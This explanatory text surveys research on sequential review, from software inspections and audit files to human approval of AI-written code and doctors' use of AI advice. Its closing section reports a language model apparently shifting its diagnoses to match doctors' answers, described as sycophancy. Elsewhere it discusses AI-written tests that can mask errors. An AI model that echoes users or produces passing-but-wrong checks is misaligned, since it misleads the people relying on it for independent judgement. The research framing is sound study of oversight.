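A tester, a designer and a user will do better than three testers only if the three viewpoints lead readers to different faults. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin checked whether they do in *Are the perspectives really different?* (2000), using the same cash-machine and parking-garage documents with 30 students at Lund University in Sweden, ten for each viewpoint.

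They found no significant difference between the viewpoints in how many faults readers found, which ones, or how quickly. In each document, the readers found 24 of the known faults between them. For ten of those 24, at least one reader from every viewpoint found the fault. When readers with one viewpoint often found a fault, readers with the others tended to find it too. Some faults were evidently easier for everyone, as in the earlier example of easy and hard faults.

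Regnell and colleagues concluded that combining several viewpoints may be no better than using one, which would remove the main reason for having viewpoints. But their experiment could detect only large differences. In simulations, their test became reliable when a viewpoint made readers 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to find one group of faults than the rest. They call these differences relatively small, but the average student found only 25% of the faults. A tester who found 30% of the faults in their own area and 20% of the others would be useful to a team, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

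The experiment also had no group that read without a viewpoint, so it can't show whether viewpoints help people read better. Writing a test or drafting a manual could make someone read more carefully without leading them to find different faults than a colleague would. If so, an office might benefit from having both reviewers produce something as they read, even if they have the same duty.

### Why the replications disagree

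Regnell and colleagues also summarised nine earlier studies. Eight compared distinct duties with ordinary reading, and one, from Trondheim, compared two versions of perspective-based reading.

| Study | Duties | Compared with | Readers | More faults found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | Fault types | Unguided and checklist | 48 students | Yes |
| Lucent | Fault types | Unguided and checklist | 18 professionals | Yes |
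| Bari | Fault types | Unguided and checklist | 30 students | No |
| Linköping | Fault types | Checklist | 24 students | No |
| Strathclyde | Fault types | Checklist | 50 students | In one of two documents |
| NASA | Viewpoints | Usual method | 26 professionals | Mostly |
| Kaiserslautern | Viewpoints | Unguided | 51 students | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | Viewpoints | Unguided | 66 students | Yes |

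The five studies of fault types used the same two documents, so the documents alone can't explain the different results. Hayes combined the five studies statistically and suggested two other explanations. The American readers were more familiar with the formal notation in the documents, and they were more likely to have driven a car with cruise control, which was less common in Europe. Hayes couldn't test either with the available data. The Strathclyde result counts against the second, because the students there, in Scotland, gained from assigned faults on the cruise-control document but not on the water-level one.

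The explanation about notation is more plausible, because someone still working out what the symbols mean has little attention left for a special procedure. Similarly, a new official who barely understands a policy area might find it hard to read a paper as the minister would.

The comparison group also matters. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments on teams that used viewpoints to read requirements documents. These teams did better than unguided teams but worse than teams with checklists, so part of the benefit of a viewpoint may come from having any guidance at all. That doesn't fit the Lucent results, where the checklist seemed to make professionals perform worse, but checklists vary a good deal in quality.

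The results were better for program code. *An internally replicated quasi-experimental comparison of checklist and perspective-based reading* covers three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, in which teams that used viewpoints found more distinct defects than teams that used checklists. A person reading code as its tester can trace what the program does with a particular input, so the viewpoint may be more useful for code than for a general description.

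Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, meaning the results may have depended on who ran the experiment. Researchers at the University of Maryland, where much of this work began, took part in four of the five studies in the table that had positive results. They may have been too hopeful about their own method or better at teaching it. Either way, an office shouldn't expect the gains that the method's inventors reported.

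More detailed instructions don't seem to help. In the Trondheim study, 48 students used either the NASA version of the viewpoints or one with more guidance. Those with more guidance took longer, reported fewer possible faults and had no higher detection rate. In the 1998 Maryland study, viewpoints helped people with little or moderate experience but made no significant difference to the most experienced, and readers who used them found fewer faults per hour. If experience has the same effect with policy papers, a detailed duty will probably help a new team leader more than a director with twenty years in the job.

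In all these experiments, reviewers recorded the faults they found before seeing anyone else's. The results therefore show how different checking duties work in blind parallel review, but not how they would work in an approval chain where the director can see the team leader's signature. The experiments also used formal inspections, which are slower and more structured than everyday approval of code changes.

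### What seniors and managers notice in an audit file

Auditing is much closer to an office's approval chain. Auditors examine a company's accounts and report whether they give a fair picture. Junior staff do much of the detailed testing and record their tests, findings and conclusions in a file of working papers. A senior reviews the file, then a manager, and finally the partner responsible for the audit. Each reviewer can see that the file has passed the earlier stages, so this is an open sequential review.

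Researchers who study audit files distinguish mechanical errors from conceptual ones. A column of figures that doesn't add up is a mechanical error. An auditor makes a conceptual error if they look for invoices missing from the accounts by testing only invoices that are already recorded there. Even if every figure in that test is right, it can't show whether any invoices are missing.

In 1994 Ramsay found that managers were better than seniors at finding conceptual errors but worse at finding mechanical ones. In 1999 Harding and Trotman also found that the ranks differed in the kinds of error they caught.

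This result is encouraging for sequential review, because managers are well placed to find the errors that seniors tend to miss. It also suggests that promotion doesn't make someone better at every part of a review. More junior staff might catch arithmetic mistakes better than partners do, and their time costs the firm much less.

An office could build on this by asking the team leader to check references, figures and dates, and the director to check whether the argument follows. But these studies show what each rank tends to notice, not what would happen if a firm told managers to stop looking at the figures. Errors of different kinds can also be connected, so a manager who spots a wrong total may realise that the test behind it makes no sense.

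Rank is only a rough guide to what a person knows. In 2002 Owhoso, Messier and Lynch studied sequential review by seniors and managers who specialised in a particular industry, and found that they were better at finding errors in that industry than outside it. A manager who mostly audits banks, for example, may see at once that a bank's allowance for bad loans looks too low, but not know what is normal for a hospital.

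Similarly, a director may know a lot about housing policy but very little about statistics. If the paper depends on a statistical model, a junior statistician may be a better reviewer than another director. In Mayer's experiments with chains of estimates, too, knowledge of the subject made a later person's changes useful.

### What separate duties gain and lose

Two reviewers who each check the whole paper spend much of their time finding the same faults. If they have distinct duties, the team leader can spend an hour on the references while the director spends an hour on the argument, so each part gets more attention for the same total effort.

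Separate duties also make each person's contribution easier to see. If a false reference appears in the published paper, the office knows who was supposed to look it up. Participants in Cymek's monitoring experiments stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback, and separate duties make such feedback easier to give. The software experiments didn't measure effort, so it remains a reasonable guess that separate duties reduce loafing.

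Giving reviewers different checking duties should also reduce the influence of an earlier approval. If the team leader has signed only for the references, the signature gives the director no reason to think that the argument is sound.

The main drawback of separate duties is that only one reader may be checking for each kind of fault. If the team leader is tired and misses the false reference, the director isn't looking for it, so a focused reader has to be much better than a general one to make up for the lost second check. Overlapping duties reduce this loss by providing a backup, even though the duplication can look wasteful. In the 1995 NASA run, readers with the designer's viewpoint found 11 faults in the cash-machine document, and readers with other viewpoints also found nine of them.

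Dividing the duties can also leave some faults that no reviewer is assigned to find. Suppose the text of a policy paper puts a programme's cost at £40 million, but a table in the appendix puts it at £60 million. The team leader, who is looking up references, has no reason to compare the two figures, and the director may never open the appendix. In the experiments with assigned faults, people also reported problems outside their own area. An office that told reviewers to stay strictly within their duties would lose those extra reports.

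One way to find gaps is to go through the errors in past papers and ask which reviewer would have caught each one. Basili and colleagues suggest choosing viewpoints in a similar way. For example, if a project's documents often leave out necessary information and the user's viewpoint reveals this best, the team could include more readers who take that viewpoint.

Majority votes also make less sense when reviewers have distinct duties. If only the team leader has looked up the references, two reviewers who haven't shouldn't outvote the team leader's objection. A paper should therefore stop if any reviewer finds a fault within their own duty, at least until someone else has checked the same point. This rule will also stop more papers that are sound.

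### When the file leaves things out

A partner who reviews an audit usually works from a file prepared by people who have already reached a conclusion. Ricchiute (1999) found that audit seniors' conclusions affected which evidence they documented in the working papers, and that partners' decisions then tended to favor the same conclusions.

A file can't hold everything, so the senior has to choose what to include. Once the senior has decided that a company is healthy, a large new order looks relevant while a late payment looks like a one-off. The senior may leave out the late payment without being dishonest, and a partner who reads every page with care may still see a healthier company than the full evidence would show.

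Suppose a senior has ten pieces of evidence about whether a company can stay in business for another year, five on each side. As in the example of reviewers' impressions, each piece is independent and doubles the odds in the direction it points. If the odds start even, the ten pieces together leave them even. The senior decides that the company will survive, and records all five favourable pieces but only one unfavourable one. Based on the recorded evidence alone, the odds of survival are 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

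Even if the firm removed the senior's conclusion and signature before passing on the file, the partner would still reach 16 to 1, and so would another partner who read the same file without seeing either colleague's verdict. Their agreement would show only that both had read the same six pieces of evidence, though it would look like strong confirmation. Blind review can't reveal the four pieces missing from the file, and neither can giving each reviewer a different duty if every duty starts from the file.

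A fingerprint verifier can examine the original print again from the beginning because it is small, but an audit partner can't repeat a whole audit. The firm can still ask the senior auditor to write down the evidence before reaching a conclusion, much as examiners in linear sequential unmasking record a print's features before seeing the suspect's print. It can also require a page for evidence against the conclusion, though a senior who has already explained away a late payment may not think it belongs there.

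A more direct remedy is to make one reviewer responsible for looking outside the file. In the example, a partner who picked three of the ten original pieces of evidence at random would have an 83% chance of picking at least one of the four that the senior left out. The partner has to choose them from the company's records, because a sample from the file could never include a missing piece. For a policy paper, the director could ask for the full list of studies found in the search, including those the draft doesn't cite, and read three of them.

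## People approving code and messages drafted by AI

An AI system that changes a program often also writes the description of the change and the tests meant to show that it works. The person approving the change, much like the audit partner, must then rely on evidence from whoever did the work.

### What a code reviewer can see

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files and run tests by themselves, now submit them too. Other developers review each pull request before somebody merges it into the program.

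The reviewer sees a list of the changed files, usually in alphabetical order, with the new and deleted lines marked. Many projects also run automated tests on every change and show whether it passed. The reviewer can approve the change, request changes or just comment. A comment can refer to specific lines or to the whole pull request, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes.

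In most review tools, everyone can see a comment as soon as its author posts it, so code review is normally open and sequential. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) contrasts this with scientific peer review, where reviewers usually judge a paper separately at first. In three popular open-source projects, each change had three to five reviewers.

Thongtanunam and Hassan studied tens of thousands of changes in two open-source systems where reviewers could see earlier votes. According to Spadini and colleagues, the pair found a link between how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone the change was to defects, although other factors mattered more. The records can't show whether reviewers copied one another or noticed the same things in the code.

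### Approval rates rose with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people become less careful as they review more AI-written code. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, and who wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers compared each person's early reviews with their later ones.

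| Average across reviewers | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews, 61% at first and 52% later, contained comments but no decision. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and reviewers wrote fewer words.

Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change. The overall rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but half of the reviewers had written 17 or fewer reviews, so their individual changes are hard to interpret.

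The median time between the submission of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time a pull request waited before anyone looked at it, so the increase doesn't mean people read more slowly. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each change.

### Better code or less careful reviewers

Approvals may have risen because reviewers were becoming careless or because the agents were writing better code. Suppose a reviewer stops 50 of the 60 faulty changes in a batch of 100. Later, the same reviewer stops only 40. The table shows two ways this could happen.

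| | Faulty changes | Changes stopped | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Later, with better code | 48 | 40 | 60 | 8 |
| Later, with less careful review | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

In both cases, approvals rise by ten percentage points and objections fall by a fifth, but slightly fewer faulty changes get through in one case and twice as many get through in the other.

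To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues first checked whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, using 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. The approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for people's changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. General leniency therefore can't explain the rise, though improvements in the agents could.

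The agents' changes stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't simply receiving shorter ones. The changes may still have had fewer faults, though.

The researchers also estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for 343 of the reviewers. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. If the agents had improved steadily for everyone, the date should have mattered more. This is the best evidence that the reviewers themselves changed, but it isn't conclusive. A person's experience and the date always increase together, so their effects are hard to separate when each person did so few reviews.

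Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rates for Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. That would make sense if the reviewers themselves had changed. But all the main agents received updates during 2025, so they might have improved together.

Yu and colleagues found that the people whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. They think the drop in comments favours habituation over justified trust, since reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would still inspect the code as thoroughly. But a reviewer who checks every line of a good change may have nothing to say about it, so better code would produce the same pattern, as the example above shows.

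Duma and colleagues found that people often use reviews to steer an agent instead of independently checking its code, so some comments on agents' work may not be criticisms. An agent that needs less steering would then receive fewer comments.

The study doesn't directly measure code quality, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't rule out that the agents got better. Researchers could settle the question by counting the faults later found in approved changes, or by planting known faults in early and late reviews.

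Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by the same person, and showing reviewers their own approval rates next to later defects, but they haven't tested any of these ideas. Showing reviewers the later defects seems the most promising, because they could see whether their growing trust was justified.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers gave a more reassuring account in a survey. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries how they review AI-written and human-written changes. Most had plenty of experience, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), uses the same survey, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

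| What respondents reported | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change if they can't check part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

In the companion paper, 125 of the 200 people who described changes in their habits said they now checked more deeply, for example by running the code themselves. Respondents were also less willing to accept a change that had passed the automated tests if AI had written it. For a change described as reorganising code without affecting what it did, 52% would probably accept a human's version without further explanation, compared with 20% for an AI system's version.

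However, they didn't report making more kinds of checks. On average, they chose 3.03 ways of checking difficult logic in human-written code and 2.90 in AI-written code. With AI-written code, they relied less on the author's reasoning and more on running tests or rewriting part of the code to see whether it worked.

These answers describe what people believe or are willing to say about their work. Respondents were asked about human-written code and then immediately about AI-written code, which may have encouraged them to report a difference. People can also be wrong about their own habits, as some of the dermatopathologists were about the influence of earlier diagnoses.

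The survey and the review records don't necessarily conflict. Someone can check AI-written code more carefully than human-written code and still become less careful over time. Survey respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes showed a smaller gap in trust, but the relationship was weak and didn't hold up in every analysis. The records are from 2025, and habits may have changed since.

Other evidence on reviewers' behaviour is mixed. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. Reviewers may have taken more care, or the code may have been worse. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

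Before reviewing an AI-written change, two thirds of respondents wanted it to pass its tests, and 57% wanted a clear description. These conditions save time, but they also remove many of the changes with obvious faults. The faults that remain may be rarer and harder to find, as in the second stage of a factory inspection.

### Drafts that look right

Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29% said that the code can look right and still be wrong. Untidy code or a clumsy sentence can be a sign that the author was careless or confused, but a fluent draft lacks these signs even if whoever produced it misunderstood the task.

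Tests written by the same AI system can make the problem worse. Suppose a shop gives a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the program gives it only to levels 3 and 4. A test that tries level 3 will pass. If the AI system misunderstood the rule, it may even write a test that expects no discount at level 2, which will also pass. Two reviewers who rely on the test results would both miss the error, so one of them has to compare the code with the shop's rule.

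Rahman and colleagues' respondents used tests more often when checking AI-written code, but were less willing to treat a pass as sufficient reason to approve it. Rahman and colleagues don't claim that AI-written tests are generally worse than other tests. An office could treat references the same way, with the director checking the references even when the list is complete and neatly formatted.

Doctors face a similar problem when software drafts their replies to patients. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

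The gap between those figures suggests that doctors edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts but left the error in. An edit therefore does not prove that someone checked the facts. A doctor might add a friendlier greeting and leave the wrong medical advice below it.

The error rate alone doesn't show that doctors would do better without drafts, because they also make mistakes when they write their own replies. Each doctor in the simulation was also the only reviewer. A second doctor might have caught some of the errors, or might have trusted a message that a colleague had approved.

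### When a colleague has already commented

Rahman and colleagues compare their study with eight earlier ones, none of which tested whether seeing another person's approval changes how someone reviews AI-written code. Several instead varied whether people knew that AI had written the code. The closest evidence comes from an older experiment on comments, which tested the effect of earlier warnings, not earlier approvals.

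Spadini and colleagues asked 85 developers to each review one of two short pieces of code. Each piece had three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Some developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of those two bugs, while the others saw no comment. The researchers counted how many people found the other bug of that type and how many found the bug of a different type.

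| Bug still to be found | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| First piece of code, same type as in the comment | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First piece of code, different type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second piece of code, same type as in the comment | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second piece of code, different type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the first difference is too large to attribute to chance. The comment on the first piece of code was about a kind of bug that reviewers don't usually look for, in which the program fails if another part of it supplies an empty value. Reviewers tend to assume that the other part has already prevented this, and the comment reminded them to check. The comment on the second piece of code was about an ordinary logic mistake, which reviewers would have looked for anyway.

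An advantage of open review over blind review is that later reviewers can see the problems earlier ones found and may check for more. If the team leader notes that reference 12 doesn't exist, a director who wouldn't otherwise have looked up any references may decide to check the other 59.

Spadini and colleagues also expected the comments to distract people from other types of bug, but found no clear sign of this and saw no reason to hide comments. But the experiment was too small to rule out some distraction. Across both pieces of code, 63% of people who saw a comment found the other type of bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a real drop of that size would matter.

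The comment in this experiment was also correct and named a specific fault, which an approval doesn't do, so the result isn't evidence that visible approvals are harmless.

### Files at the end of the list

Reviewers usually start with the first file on the screen, so the order of the files could affect which faults they find. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files near the end of the list received fewer comments. This was still true after they accounted for the amount of code added and for test files, which attract fewer comments and tend to come last alphabetically.

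They then ran an experiment with 106 developers, who each reviewed five files. The first and last files each contained one bug, and the two bugs were unrelated. The researchers swapped these files for about half of the participants. One bug was the shop discount that left out customers at level 2, and the other was a missing instruction that made the program overcharge some customers for shipping.

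| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for the shipping bug could be. Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When asked afterwards, about three quarters said the file's position hadn't affected whether they found the bug.

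These results offer more support for varying the order than the breast-screening trial did, because code reviewers do seem to give later files less attention.

The average benefit would still be modest. Suppose two reviewers work independently and find the discount bug at the rates in the table. If the bug is equally likely to be in the first file or the last, at least one of them finds it 72% of the time when they read the files in the same order and 75% when they read them in opposite orders. Opposite orders raise the pair's detection rate from 59% to 75% for a bug in the last file, but lower it from 85% to 75% for a bug in the first.

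Another option is to put the files that most need attention first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found that ordering files by their code changes placed the problematic ones better than alphabetical order did. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports a test where 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments when the files were in a new order, and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention. This approach depends on knowing where the problems are likely to be. A faulty file that seems harmless would end up at the bottom of both reviewers' lists.

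More comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers find more faults. In *Does Order Matter?* (2026), files near the top received more comments but were disproportionately likely to contain bugs that reviewers had missed. Difficult files may both receive more comments and contain more bugs, and many comments concern style or ask for clarification. Counting comments could therefore mislead an office about how carefully someone has reviewed a paper.

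The same study found that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. Ten more files would lower them by about 60%. An AI system can add twenty pages to a draft in a minute, all of which the director has to read. For a long AI-drafted paper, splitting the review into smaller parts may therefore help more than asking the director to start from the back, if each part gets its own review time.

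## AI verdicts given before or after a reviewer's own

An AI system can both draft and check papers. Suppose it checks the policy paper for false references and marks the doubtful ones before the director starts reading. The office can show the director these marks from the start or wait until the director has recorded a verdict.

### Circuit boards already checked by a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people search less carefully after a machine has already searched. The researchers asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. As in Cymek's mammogram experiments, participants sharpened blurred pictures bit by bit, and the researchers recorded how much area they sharpened and how long they took.

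About half of the students received boards with red marks showing the defects that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly found, and they had to add any it had missed. The others worked alone on unmarked boards while Panda handled a different set. In fact, Panda only moved a webcam over trays of boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance.

The marks were perfect for the first three blocks of 80 pictures. In the fourth block, they left out five of the 24 defects.

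Both groups uncovered about 90% of the picture area and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to 11, with no clear difference between them on either measure. But students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects, while students who followed the robot found 3.30.

The researchers call this difference significant, but their p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The scores also varied more among students who followed the robot, so the marks may have affected some of them much more than others.

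In Cymek's open mammogram experiment, the trusted partner suddenly stopped marking anything, and second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone. The robot, Panda, kept marking most of the defects, which may be why its lapse did more harm, although the two experiments also differed in task and partner. The robot experiment had no group that followed a human inspector, so it can't show whether people trust a robot more than a colleague.

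The robot was still useful. If the students kept its correct marks, they and the robot together found about 22.3 of the 24 defects in the last block (93%), while people working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. If the students had been as attentive as people working alone, the joint figure would have been about 97%.

### Looking without attending

Moving a mouse over a picture soon becomes routine. Noticing a crack takes more thought, because the inspector has to compare each part with what an undamaged one looks like. An inspector can keep moving the mouse while doing less comparing, and the computer will record the same area and time.

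*Lean back or lean in?* cites two earlier studies with similar results. In Manzey and colleagues' study, people using an automatic assistant opened the information they needed to detect its error, but they missed the error and had no idea what the information had been. In Sarter and colleagues' study, most of the pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

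The circuit-board experiment didn't measure attention directly, so this explanation is inferred from the missed defects. The red marks may also have drawn the students' eyes away from unmarked parts of the board. Students in both groups rated their own effort similarly. Brewer Gillham (2023), in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, quotes Onnasch's warning that people tend to lose much more motivation in longer shifts with little feedback than in a 90-minute experiment.

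An office that records how long a director keeps a paper open, or whether they scroll to the end, would therefore learn little about how carefully they read it. It would learn more by planting a few false references that the AI system leaves unmarked and counting how many the director finds.

### Recording a provisional verdict first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings, such as signs of disease, were present. Eleven saw the AI system's advice from the start. The other eight recorded provisional verdicts before seeing the advice and could then revise them.

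When the AI system flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own verdict before seeing the flag. The table covers the findings experts were most likely to agree on, where the researchers could be most confident about the right answer.

| Radiologists' accuracy | Advice at once | Advice after a provisional verdict |
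|---|---|---|
| When the AI system was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI system was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The delay seems to have protected somewhat against bad advice, but it also made good advice less useful. These differences are small for a study of 19 people, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Recording a verdict first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

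Radiologists who had recorded a verdict revised only 70 of 10,560 decisions, including about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI system. People can also anchor on their own first answer, and a director who has just approved a paper may look for reasons to dismiss the marks that arrive afterwards.

Later studies found that people made better use of advice when it came after they had formed their own view. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) compared physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, physicians who received it together with the clinical information, and physicians who received none. Those who received it after their initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least. The physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice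 that contradicted their first diagnosis.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to physicians reading the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI system's reasoning. The veterinary radiologists received only flags and confidence scores, without any reasoning, which may explain why they seldom changed their minds. Yin's physicians also thought aloud as they worked, and doing so may have made them more careful.

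Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy doctors worked through written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Those who saw the AI system's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient's care.

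When the AI's advice came second, doctors in the trial did revise their answers, mostly for the better. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The gains were also larger, totalling 102 points compared with 13 points lost. However, the cases were written summaries, with the patient's history and test results already collected.

A provisional verdict also lets a reviewer express doubt before seeing the AI's advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When they had money at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. If an office lets reviewers leave the references marked as unchecked, they might stop using this option once an AI system has supplied an answer.

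The office can also compare the provisional verdict with the final one to see what the advice changed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as a standard way for researchers to measure how much people rely on AI advice, and uses it with advice from several AI systems in turn.

### Alerts in German breast screening

An AI system can give some of its advice before a reviewer's verdict and some after. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a German system that does this in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The system tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal before radiologists read them. If a radiologist clears a mammogram that the system rates as highly suspicious, it shows an alert that marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

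Radiologists used the system for 260,739 women. They saw an alert for 2,233 and accepted it for 1,077. These alerts led to 541 women being recalled for further tests, of whom 204 were diagnosed with cancer. That is fewer than three recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alert, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram.

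These radiologists changed their verdicts much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. The alerts were rare and pointed to a specific place, and accepting one only sent the case to a group discussion, which is easier than admitting a mistake that nobody else will review.

The effect of the early reassurance is harder to assess. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but mammograms with nothing suspicious are quicker to read anyway. The system also rated the comparison group's mammograms without showing radiologists the result, so mammograms rated normal can be compared across the two groups. In each group, at least one radiologist objected to about 5% of them. But among women whose mammograms were rated normal, radiologists found cancer in 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group.

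That might mean the tags made radiologists miss cancers, but the comparison rests on only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other. Radiologists also chose when to use the system, and tended to use it for mammograms it rated normal. If the tags did cause harm, the alerts appear to have done more good. After adjustment for such differences, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the group without AI, and slightly fewer recalls. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the system.

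An office could adopt the late alert without the early reassurance. If the director approved a paper containing a reference that the AI system had marked as false, the system would then highlight the reference for the director to recheck.

### When the AI system is more accurate

The case for showing advice first is strongest when the AI system is usually right and people would otherwise cling to their own mistakes. Let a be the share of its advice that is right. Suppose that showing advice first raises the reviewer's accuracy by g when the advice is right and lowers it by l when the advice is wrong. Showing it first is better overall if

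a × g > (1 − a) × l, or a > l ÷ (g + l).

In Fogliato and colleagues' table, radiologists who saw the AI's advice first, rather than after making their own judgment, were two percentage points more accurate when the advice was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. By those figures, advice should come first if it is right more than two thirds of the time. The AI was right about 94% of the time across all findings. If it was equally accurate on the findings in the table, showing its advice first would raise the radiologists' accuracy by about 1.6 points. The table's figures are too uncertain to make that estimate reliable, but the same reasoning applies to any pair of reviewers.

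Overall accuracy can be a misleading value for *a* when faults are rare. If one of sixty references is false, a system that approves every reference is right 98% of the time but catches no false ones. An office should work out *a* separately for false references and decide how many needless queries it would accept to catch one more false reference.

Experiments with teams also favour early advice, provided the advice is good. According to *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper, teams made better predictions when the advice came early because they adopted it more readily. But early advice also led them to put less effort into understanding the problem together, and it made their decisions worse when the algorithm was poor. *It Depends on the Timing* found that teams developing a new product did better when a chatbot helped in the first half of the task. That chatbot gave the teams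 missing information to reason with rather than a verdict.

Late AI advice can also be unwelcome. *The Devil's Advocate* argues that a contradiction stands out more once an expert has committed to an answer, and that it can threaten the professional identity of senior experts in particular. A director may take an AI's correction worse after reaching a verdict than if the AI's verdict had been there from the start.

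If the AI system is less accurate than the person it replaces, the second reviewer has more errors to correct. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers always saw the first reader's marks. They decided correctly 80.8% of the time when the first reader was an AI system and 85.0% when it was a radiologist, mainly because the AI system raised more false alarms.

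With radiologist and AI first readers combined, the second readers removed 193 false alarms and found 20 missed cancers, but they also added 55 false alarms and dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly. They were about twice as likely to overturn a mistake by the AI system as one by a radiologist, and they made more corrections when they knew who or what had made the marks. But the AI system had apparently marked all 13 of the dismissed cancers, so their scepticism also led them to reject correct findings.

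### When the AI system sees the reviewer's answer

The order can also influence the AI system. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI system had instructions to analyse the case independently before comparing its answers with theirs.

The researchers examined 29 cases in which the doctor answered first and 29 in which the AI system did. The AI system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but only 3% when the AI system went first. The overlap in recommended next steps was 52% when the doctor went first and 24% when the AI system did.

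If doctors had simply copied the AI system, a language model of the kind behind chatbots, their answers should have overlapped more with its answers when it went first. More likely, the model was adjusting its answers to match the doctors'. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that may arise in training because people rate agreeable answers more highly. They made the comparison after the trial on a small sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

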